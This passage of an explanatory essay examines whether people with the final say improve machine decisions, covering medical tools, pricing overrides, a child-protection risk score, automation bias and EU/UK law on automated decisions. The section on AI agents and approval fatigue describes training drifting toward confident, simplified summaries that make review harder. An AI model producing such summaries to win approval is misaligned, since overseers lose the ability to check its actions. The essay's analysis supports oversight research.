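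A hospital could let doctors choose an option outside the list if they record a reason. This would protect the patient with the allergy and show the hospital where its lists fail. It would also lose some of the accuracy if doctors left the list too often. The wildfire study did not test this option.

### Showing the reasons for a prediction

Explanations are meant to help a person judge the machine's answer while leaving the choice to her. In a December 2025 study, Furby and colleagues tested models that first predict concepts people can recognise and then derive an answer from them. A skin disease model, for example, estimates whether an image shows features such as "plaque" or "scale" before it predicts whether the condition is malignant. A doctor who disagrees about a feature can change its value with a slider, which the researchers call an intervention, and see whether the prediction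 changes.

Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images with such a model, which was right on seven of them. They were right 78.3% of the time and agreed with the model's initial prediction 77.5% of the time. Each image had only two possible answers, so these figures imply that they accepted about half of the model's wrong predictions and rejected about a tenth of its right ones. No group worked without the model, so the study cannot show how many of these errors they would have made anyway.

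The doctors agreed with the initial prediction on 65.6% of the images where they intervened and 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues interpret the lower figure as better-calibrated trust, because it is close to the model's accuracy of 70%. But a similar percentage doesn't show that the doctors accepted the right predictions. A doctor who agrees with the model on seven images out of ten could be right on all ten, if she accepts only its seven right answers, or on just four, if she accepts four right answers and all three wrong ones. Accuracy was almost the same for doctors who intervened (78.6%) and those who did not (78.0%).

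In the second study, 104 people without professional experience played blackjack while a model suggested moves. The researchers compared an accurate model with a less accurate one and judged moves against a standard strategy guide. The table shows the groups that had no sliders.

| Model and explanation | Agreement with the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | 79.8% | 84.6% |
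| Accurate model, concepts shown | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate model, no explanation | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Less accurate model, concepts shown | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Showing the concepts increased both agreement and accuracy. Both increases were statistically significant, but only narrowly, and the researchers ran many tests on small groups. Interventions did not significantly improve accuracy, although agreement was 86.7% in games with them and 77.1% in games without.

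Even that rise in agreement is not clear evidence of trust. The measure counted a player as agreeing if their move matched any prediction the model made while they adjusted the sliders. If only the initial prediction counts, agreement was 76.7% with interventions and 77.1% without. Some players may have changed the concepts until the model suggested the move they already preferred.

The sliders also gave people less influence than they seemed to. In the skin study, only 14 of the 93 interventions changed the model's prediction. People often made the concept values more accurate, but the model's answers mostly did not improve, apparently because the model weighted the concepts differently than people did. A hospital that offers such controls should check that correcting a concept value tends to improve the diagnosis.

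### Changing how the problem looks

All these designs start from the machine's answer, or at least its ranking of the answers. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, instead train a machine to present the problem so that people can solve it themselves. Ordinary training minimises the errors in the machine's predictions. Their method minimises the expected loss from the person's decision,

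E[ℓ(y, h(γ(x)))]

where x is the case, γ(x) is the way the machine displays it, h is the person's response to the display, y is the true outcome and ℓ is the loss. Nobody has a formula for h, so the method collects people's decisions on the current displays and fits a model that imitates them. It then adjusts the displays so that the imitation makes better decisions, shows the new displays to people, and repeats the process.

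In one experiment, 12 computer science students looked at flat pictures of three-dimensional clouds of points. Each cloud formed an X or an O, but only when viewed from the right angle. The students never received a suggested answer or learned whether they were right. The machine used their responses to rotate the view, and their average accuracy rose from 68% to 91% in five rounds.

In a harder test, online workers approved or rejected real loan applications. Some also saw, next to the data, a computer-generated face whose expression represented the machine's advice. Accuracy was 57.5% with the data alone and 69% with the trained face, about the same as with a predicted probability. The machine alone reached 73%. The face seems to have changed how people worked, however. Of those who saw it, 83% reported using the data at least as much as the advice, compared with 47% of those who saw the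 predicted probability.

Hilgard and colleagues also simulated doctors who knew how long patients had waited before coming to hospital, information the machine lacked. A conventional model used race and income to predict risk partly because they were correlated with this delay. A simulated doctor who added the delay to the model's advice counted it twice, and her accuracy was 67.4%. The new method learned to leave race and income out, and her accuracy rose to 100%. Real doctors are less predictable than these, but the example shows why the best advice depends on what the person will add to it. With multicalibration, the doctor gives her opinion first, which deals with the same problem.

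A more familiar way to help people reach their own answer is to show them similar past cases. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023) chooses these cases using a measure of similarity made to resemble people's judgments. The paper reports 95.3% accuracy with this method in tests with online workers. Examples chosen using an ordinary classifier's measure of similarity helped less than a simpler baseline, apparently because they confused people.

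Reframing leaves every option open, unlike a narrowed list, and does not require the person to defer to a number. Its influence can be harder to notice, though. A doctor can see that a list has only three antibiotics on it, and she can reject a recommendation she thinks is wrong. But if a display makes one answer look obvious, she may not realise that the designers trained it to produce that answer. Hilgard and colleagues acknowledge that such a system has to learn people's biases to correct them, and that its goals may conflict with those of its users.

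A display trained on spending would have the same fault as the clinic's spending model, but nurses who used it might believe they were judging need for themselves. The clinic can check for this by giving nurses test cases in which the sicker patient costs less. If they choose the sicker patient from the original records but not from the display, the display is causing them to favour spending over need.

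## Do people with the final say improve the result?

A doctor who has the final say can do better with a machine's advice than she would alone, but worse than the machine would alone. Whether the result is an improvement therefore depends on which of the two it is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates this with two tasks from an earlier experiment, in which people saw an AI's prediction before they answered.

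| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI raised people's accuracy on the hotel reviews by 14 percentage points, but leaving the whole task to the AI would have added another 4. With the birds, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone.

A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a tool needs to compare doctors who use it with doctors alone. To learn whether the doctors' final say makes decisions more accurate, it needs to compare doctors who use the tool with the tool alone. Outperforming both is the hardest test, and researchers call that result human-AI synergy. If the law or the hospital's ethics rules out leaving the decision to the tool, the comparison with doctors alone matters most.

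### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

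The same researchers have since examined experiments with generative AI, such as language models, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. Almost none of the studies had appeared in the earlier analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Number of results | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 include AI alone |
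| Person with AI against person alone (95% interval) | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI against the better of the two (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Newer AI has therefore not closed the gap, though it has not clearly widened it, because the intervals overlap and the 2026 figure shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The gain over people alone may be overestimated, since reported gains were larger in smaller experiments. The agents may also have misread some papers. In samples of 30 papers, a second AI agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but these checks were small and two AI systems can make the same mistake.

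In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, people with AI did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The 2026 analysis makes this pattern less certain. People again gained a lot over working alone when the AI was stronger, but not when they were stronger.

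In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, the result also depended on the kind of task. When people working with AI chose between fixed options, such as whether to treat a patient, they scored 0.27 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 higher. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a writer can supply the idea and leave the routine passages to the AI, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each produce a complete answer.

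The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is somewhat like deferral. It also linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, although the 2024 analysis had found no such effect. The 2026 analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, and its researchers treat these patterns as ideas for future experiments.

### Overrides in shops and warehouses

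Employees often have information that a company's data lacks, and field studies can show whether they use it well. At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can replace it with a larger one. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that these overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices. The managers follow fashion closely and can react to a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they set the same discount for a product in every country, even where demand differs.

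The researchers, most of whom worked for Zalando, ran two experiments that blocked managers' overrides of the algorithm's prices for randomly chosen groups of products. The first covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. It included only the worse half of the overrides, judged beforehand by comparing the company's forecasts of profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30%, reduced revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. The increase in profit is probably so large because some of these products lost money at the managers' prices.

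The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override in the treatment group. Among products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly overall. Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse half appeared to increase it, though not significantly. The company would therefore probably earn more by blocking only the worst overrides than by blocking all or none. However, the experiments may have been too short to capture some benefits of overrides, such as when a manager discounts coats in January to avoid a full warehouse in spring.

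A seller of car parts had similar results. According to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), managers' overrides reduced profit overall, but managers did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing. They did worse on mature and declining products, for which the tool presumably had a longer sales history. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, also concludes that managers can improve forecasts when past data are scarce or conditions are uncertain, but that their overrides can do harm when managers respond to pressure from stakeholders or to poorly designed incentives.

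People can also override a system out of habit. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none.

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba, where software specifies which box to use and how to pack it. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure. In the first, the worker has better information and finds a better solution. For example, a worker might know that a jacket folds flat and fits a smaller box. In the second, the instructions are too complicated, so a worker might take a larger box because the specified one requires an awkward arrangement.

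Sun and colleagues then changed the software to account for workers' likely behaviour and randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. They report that, among the packages the new version targeted, the share that workers moved to larger boxes fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Workers could still choose another box, so the improvement came from better instructions.

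### A risk score in child protection

Teams of social workers in a Colorado county meet on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether a risk score improved these decisions. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. It used the family's past records but not the new allegation, which the team heard in full.

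The trial lasted 17 months and covered 4,681 children. The researchers randomly assigned households so that teams could see the score for some families but not others. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The tool did not recommend actions and teams were free to decide, so there was no override rate in the usual sense.

Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Yet the teams investigated about the same share of families, roughly 30%, and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. They chose better in other ways, and investigators discovered injuries in about 11% of the children they investigated, up from 6%.

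When teams had the score, they more often mentioned in their notes who else was in the family and what had changed recently. Grimon and Mills infer that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new report. The workers could then correct for what the score omitted. For example, a child with no history of reports might have a low score, but state law requires an investigation if there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse. A child with a high score may have had an investigation a few months earlier, so another visit might achieve little.

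The trial is good evidence that professionals with the final say can use a score well, but it only compared them with professionals who had no score. Legal and practical obstacles ruled out letting the algorithm decide alone, so the researchers used modelling to argue that professionals with the score also outperform the algorithm. The reduction in the harm index was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the parts of the index in advance, but not how to combine them. They also left out 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool.

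### When an override helps

In all these settings, people could improve on the machine when they knew something relevant that the machine did not use. But when there are two possible answers, overrides improve accuracy only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases they override. If a tool is right 90% of the time and a doctor overrides it in 100 cases chosen at random, she corrects about 10 errors and makes about 90 new ones. As the tool improves, she needs better information to find the cases where it is probably wrong.

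Judges who set bail seem to find it difficult to improve on an algorithm's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimate that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Some judges evidently do improve the result, so a court that measured each judge's overrides could learn from the best judges.

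Accuracy is the wrong standard, however, when one error is much worse than the other. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose chance of pneumonia is above 1%, and the X-ray tool advises against treating one of them. If she notices something at the bedside that raises the chance to 5%, she should override the tool, even though 95% of such patients won't have pneumonia. A hospital that looked only at how often her overrides were right would wrongly tell her to stop.

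We also learn little about rare disasters from average results. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention automatic pricing that led to a $23 million textbook, and an error that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who looked at those prices would have known they were wrong. If no such error happens during a two-week trial, the results won't include the benefit of having people there to catch one.

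### Why people accept bad advice and reject good advice

Automation bias is one reason people with the final say achieve less than they could. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, described in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. Skilled professionals are vulnerable too, including the clinicians who saw wrong predictions in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

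People also reject good advice, especially after they have seen the machine make a mistake. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a forecasting experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which people relied clearly less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a single error, while a similar error by a human adviser had little effect. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. It can lead to worse decisions, because a single error is weak evidence against a tool that is right 90% of the time.

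In the pricing experiment, participants often adopted the algorithm but then overrode particular recommendations. When a rival undercut it, the algorithm responded with low prices until both players had charged the lowest one, then returned to a high price. When participants overrode it, they more often went below the recommended price than above it, which prolonged the low prices. These overrides made sellers less likely to keep prices high, which customers in a real market would probably welcome.

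Automation bias and algorithm aversion need opposite corrections. If a hospital tells its doctors to trust the tool more, they will reject fewer of its right answers but accept more of its wrong ones. The doctors need to tell right answers from wrong ones, which takes time and attention.

ESMT Berlin's *Master machine learning in your workplace (without draining your human batteries)*, in which researchers summarise their own work, explains that machine input can reduce missed cases but increase false alarms and slow decisions down. These problems are worse when people are short of time, as they often are, or doing several tasks at once. A hospital that introduces a tool to save time and then gives each doctor more films to read may therefore leave doctors too rushed for their judgement to be useful.

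Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Suppose a tool is right on 950 of 1,000 films, and a doctor who never rejects a right answer catches half of its 50 errors. Together they are right on 975. If she loses practice and catches only a tenth of the errors, they are right on 955. Accuracy falls by only two percentage points, which the hospital might not notice, but the number of errors that reach patients rises from 25 to 45. Most experiments are too short to show this decline, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the estimates in their 2026 analysis do not cover learning or the retention of skills.

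### Reliable tools and complacent users

Research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, suggests that the danger of complacency grows as a tool becomes more reliable. A doctor has to keep checking a tool that is often wrong, but stops when it is nearly always right because checking seems pointless. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Both experts and novices become complacent, and training does not reliably prevent it. Complacency stops mattering only when a tool makes almost no errors.

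Philosophers who have applied this research to machine learning conclude that organisations should generally use such tools for high-stakes decisions only if the tools are significantly better than people at the task. They allow some exceptions, notably for plainly imperfect tools that supply information people lack, since users are less likely to trust these blindly. To illustrate their reasoning, suppose a doctor is right on 88% of films without a tool and, when she has one, never rejects its right answers.

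| Accuracy of the tool alone | Share of its errors that she catches | Accuracy of the doctor with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 60% | 94% |
| 85% | 10% | 86.5% |
| 95% | 10% | 95.5% |

The weaker tool helps an attentive doctor a great deal, but a complacent doctor does worse with it than without it. The stronger tool helps even a doctor who hardly checks it. Requiring a tool to be better than people therefore protects patients from doctors' complacency, but it also rules out some tools that would have helped.

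The evidence is mixed on whether the rule would exclude useful tools. In the 2024 meta-analysis, tools that were weaker than people produced the best joint results, as in the bird example, so a strict version of the rule would have excluded some of the most useful tools. The child-protection score also helped even though it ignored the allegation, but it probably falls under the exception for imperfect tools with a clear gap in their information. The 2026 analysis supports the rule more, since people gained little from generative AI that was weaker than they were. None of this evidence tests the argument directly, because complacency may take months to develop and an AI that is right 73% of the time is hardly reliable enough to cause it.

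The 2024 analysis found that when a tool is better than people, giving people the final say usually made the result worse than the tool's result alone. An organisation that follows the rule will therefore tend to choose tools that are more accurate on average when its staff don't have the final say. It may still have good reasons to keep a person in charge, such as the chance of a disaster or the need for someone to answer for the decision, but it should not claim that the person makes decisions more accurate on average unless it has measured this.

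"Better than people" is also ambiguous, because a tool can be more accurate overall but worse on unusual patients, or make fewer errors but more of the kind that doctors consider 99 times as bad. The rule is a sensible default for a hospital that has no evidence of how its doctors perform with the tool. But if a trial shows that its own doctors do better with a weaker tool, and still do after several months, the hospital has good grounds to use it.

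### Approval fatigue with AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the worry about complacency to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Their central claim is that overseeing an automated system weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The position paper draws on earlier research and does not report a new experiment.

Someone who uses an agent has to judge a long series of actions rather than one number. A manager whose agent is buying 20 laptops might have to approve each search, email and payment, and after the first 30 requests she may stop reading them. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. They cite research on experienced software developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions save time, but developers who rely on them would miss an action that departed from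 the plan or an error that the tests did not cover.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, simplified summaries, which make careful review even harder. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers are using approval as a proxy for a correct action that someone has checked, much as the clinic used spending as a proxy for need.

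Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because tired people do not read them closely. Both arguments are plausible, but much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from older kinds of automation, users' own reports and early findings, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence supports taking the risk seriously, but it does not show how much skill people lose when they supervise agents, or how quickly.

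### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking people to record their own judgement before they see the advice. This is meant to counter automation bias, because people are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming an opinion. It also lets a hospital count how often the advice turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the reverse. However, the step adds time to every case, and a doctor who has already committed to an answer may be slower to accept a good correction. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so a hospital may have to make the step mandatory.

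People can be reluctant to use an imperfect algorithm (algorithm aversion), but Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2016 that they are more willing if they can adjust its output. A hospital could allow limited adjustments by letting doctors change a risk estimate by up to five percentage points without explanation and asking for a reason for any larger change. A strict limit would be dangerous because the most valuable override may be a large one, such as rejecting a recommended drug to which the patient is allergic.

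Zalando's experiments support a different limit, which is to block the overrides that a forecast predicts will do badly. But the forecast comes from the same kind of data as the algorithm's price, so when a manager is right because she has seen a trend missing from the data, the forecast may rank her override among the worst. The ranking worked on average in the experiments. To protect good overrides that the forecast ranks badly, a company could send blocked overrides to a second manager, or let a small random share of them go ahead and measure the results.

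Feedback can show people whether they are still catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the machine's output. If a doctor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the hospital can estimate that she catches about 60% of similar errors, although with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Planted errors may also keep her alert, because they make errors more common. The hospital has to remove any she misses before they affect a patient, and doctors may reasonably object if managers use the results to judge their performance. Researchers still need to test how well the method works with AI tools.

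Skitka and colleagues found experimentally in 2000 that making people answerable for accuracy reduced automation bias, although a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey did not consider the result conclusive. Parasuraman and Manzey also warn that adding a second person may not help, because people who share a monitoring task tend to make less effort. Feedback can also go to the designers instead of the users. The randomised Alibaba trial provides evidence that learning from workers' departures from the instructions improves those instructions.

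Regular practice without the machine is meant to preserve skill. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand sometimes, which The Straits Times presents as a lesson from decades of automation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same for people who supervise AI, along with breaks and rotation between tasks. The case for practice rests mainly on experience in aviation and what psychologists know about unused skills, not on trials with current AI tools. A hospital could test the practice cheaply by having half its doctors read one batch of films a week without the AI tool, then comparing how many of the tool's errors each group catches after six months.

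## When does a person in the loop control the outcome?

Even a skilled and attentive reviewer has no control over a decision that took effect before the file reached her. Suppose a benefits office uses software that recommends approving or refusing each claim, and a caseworker signs every decision. Her signature shows that she was involved, but not that she could have changed the result or knew enough to tell whether she should.

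### Five conditions for control

To control the outcome, the caseworker needs the authority to change it, relevant information, enough time, the competence to recognise a wrong recommendation, and a way to correct the decision before it causes harm. She lacks authority if only her manager can reverse a refusal. She lacks information if her screen shows "refuse" but not the missing payslip behind it. If she receives 50 files half an hour before the day's payments go out, she has 36 seconds for each. She may not recognise a wrong recommendation if nobody has told her that the software misreads irregular wages. Her correction comes too late if the claimant has already lost her home.

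Control fails if any one of the five conditions is missing. If each condition held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in about 59%.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar list by Sterz and colleagues. It requires the overseer to have an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Intentions are a useful addition because a caseworker who mainly wants to clear her queue could have all the authority, information and time she needs and still approve everything.

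A person with the authority to override a machine may have too little time to change the outcome, as happened in a fatal crash in March 2018. An Uber test car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an operator at the wheel who could take over at any moment. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified the pedestrian for the next 4.1 seconds, for example as a bicycle. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and first warned the operator 0.2 seconds before. The operator, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. An attentive operator might have seen the danger without a warning, but the warning came too late to help because 0.2 seconds is roughly a person's reaction time.

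### What a person's answer can change

Advice, approval and monitoring differ in what happens if nobody responds. Chiodo and colleagues instead classify systems by how much a person's response can change the outcome. They use the oracle machine, an idea from computability theory, which studies what programs can compute in principle. An oracle machine can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their version, the source is a person.

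A question is a "real query" only if different answers can lead the program to different sets of possible outputs. The person can also stop the program, which then produces no output, but the power to stop it does not make a query real.

| Setup | Real queries | How a benefits claim might work |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The software decides, and the caseworker can only let the decision through or stop it |
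| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The software presents its analysis, and the caseworker's answer is the decision |
| Involved interaction | Two or more, possibly without a fixed limit | The software asks whether a deposit was wages or a loan, recalculates, asks about rent, and continues |

In computability theory terms, endpoint action is a many-one reduction of the decision to the person, and involved interaction is a Turing reduction. With the same person, a Turing reduction can solve more problems, so Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety and control.

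The formalism ignores some human limits, as the paper acknowledges. Software that asks a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions could instead show one list of the results for every combination of answers, which would make it an endpoint action. A person can answer 20 questions, but the list would have 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, which is too many to read.

The power to stop a decision is also more useful than the word "trivial" suggests. If the caseworker stops a payment, the claimant gets no money, just as if the caseworker had refused the claim. She can therefore prevent wrong payments, but she can't correct a wrong refusal, because stopping it also leaves the claimant without money. So whether a stop button gives someone control depends on which error matters most. A doctor who can only cancel the X-ray tool's prescriptions can prevent unnecessary treatment, but she can't treat a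 patient whose pneumonia the tool missed, an error she considers 99 times as bad.

Asking the caseworker more questions does not always give them more control, because the software might ignore the answers or give them almost no weight. In Furby and colleagues' skin disease study, for example, most corrections left the model's prediction unchanged. Chiodo and colleagues accept that many small interactions may barely affect the output, and that long exchanges can tire people. Engineers can check whether an answer affects the result by entering the opposite answer in a test copy of the software.

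### Responsibility against explanation

Chiodo and colleagues claim that every setup must trade off explaining a decision against assigning responsibility for it. Suppose the software asks the caseworker six questions before it refuses a claim. The record of questions and answers helps the office explain the refusal. But if the refusal was wrong, the fault could lie in her answer to the second question, in the weight the software gave that answer, or in a fifth question that it asked only because of that answer. With endpoint action, responsibility looks clear because one person makes a single decision at the end, but perhaps nobody knows how the software reached its recommendation.

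This difficulty is real, but it can sometimes be avoided. The office can change the second answer, run the software again and see whether the claim succeeds. This may not settle the matter if the new answer leads to questions that nobody asked the claimant, or if two wrong answers were each enough to cause the refusal, so that correcting only one changes nothing. In simpler cases, a good record makes it easier to explain the decision and find the mistake.

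A signature shows who approved the refusal, but that person may not have caused the error. Chiodo and colleagues warn against using the person as a scapegoat. For cases where nobody can untangle the causes, they suggest looking at how British courts handled the cases of workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. The courts divided liability in proportion to each employer's share of the exposure, without requiring proof of which employer had caused the disease. A court could similarly divide liability between a software supplier and an office, although measuring their shares would be harder than counting years of exposure.

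### What the law requires

European and British law set three main standards for human involvement, and one of them does not apply yet.

| Rule | What it covers | Basic requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Solely automated decisions about a person with legal or similarly significant effects | Prohibited, with exceptions | Since May 2018 |
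| Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | Significant decisions about a person without meaningful human involvement | Mostly allowed, with safeguards | Since 5 February 2026 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | The system's design must allow people to oversee it effectively | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

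The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment by the CJEU, the EU's highest court, made this harder. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score but would not disclose how it weighted the data, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case noted that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not have the information.

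The CJEU ruled that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on to decide whether to enter into a contract. The law firm Michalsons, which quotes this wording, explains that the case then went back to the German court to decide whether national law permitted such scoring. Bristows, another law firm, notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who have never invoked it.

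The CJEU looked at how lenders used the score in practice and, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, noted that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. This is strong evidence that the score mattered, but it does not prove that loan officers had no control. Officers who studied every file carefully might also refuse nearly everyone with a very low score. To tell the two situations apart, someone would have to test what officers do when the score is wrong.

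The Dutch data protection authority recently fined Uber for deactivating drivers' accounts without human involvement. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber did this automatically between 2018 and 2022 when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber strongly disagrees and says its policies include human reviews. Uber has appealed. The timing of any such reviews matters because a review after deactivation can restore a driver's account but not the fares already missed.

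British law has moved away from a general prohibition. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that the new articles replaced Article 22 in the UK and are more permissive, relying on safeguards instead. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what a reviewer should do and have:

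- She assesses the decision at a point when she can still affect it.
- She is able to influence the outcome.
- She has the discretion and authority to change it.
- She has the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks.
- She takes the relevant data and factors into account.

These criteria cover most of the conditions for control, but they do not specify how long a review should take. An office could give its caseworkers authority, training and complete files, but only 36 seconds for each claim. That office would risk failing to meet the guidance, which requires active involvement rather than a token gesture.

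The ICO also says that the criteria apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. If the benefits software decides 700 routine claims and sends 300 difficult ones to caseworkers, the 700 have no meaningful human involvement, however well the caseworkers handle the rest. Designing the system does not count as human involvement either. A shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept has made that decision itself, even if a machine applies it. But when software rates someone as a risk based on her payment history, the ICO treats the rating as the system's decision.

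The British standard could still change. Mondaq's August 2026 article *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* forecast final guidance that summer and a statutory code of practice no earlier than 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

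Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the design of the system rather than a particular decision. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to provide high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

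These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a recent amendment postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, which would include the benefits software. Systems built into products covered by EU safety legislation have until August 2028.

Article 14 does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch, so its effect largely depends on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. On a podcast by the Oxford Internet Institute, the researcher Johann Laux gave an example of how a checklist can fail. A company hands its overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are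 bad, then ticks the box for instruction. The company would have to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions work. Laux accepted that such tests are slow and costly, but he pointed out that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a person is overseeing it, and that this trust is misplaced if the oversight does not work.

### An audit of 1,000 decisions

Suppose auditors investigate 1,000 of the office's claims and establish the right answer for each. The software's recommendation was wrong for 80. Caseworkers overrode it 60 times, correcting 36 errors and replacing 24 correct recommendations with wrong decisions. The number of wrong decisions fell from 80 to 68 (80 − 36 + 24). The other 44 of the software's 80 errors (55%) reached claimants.

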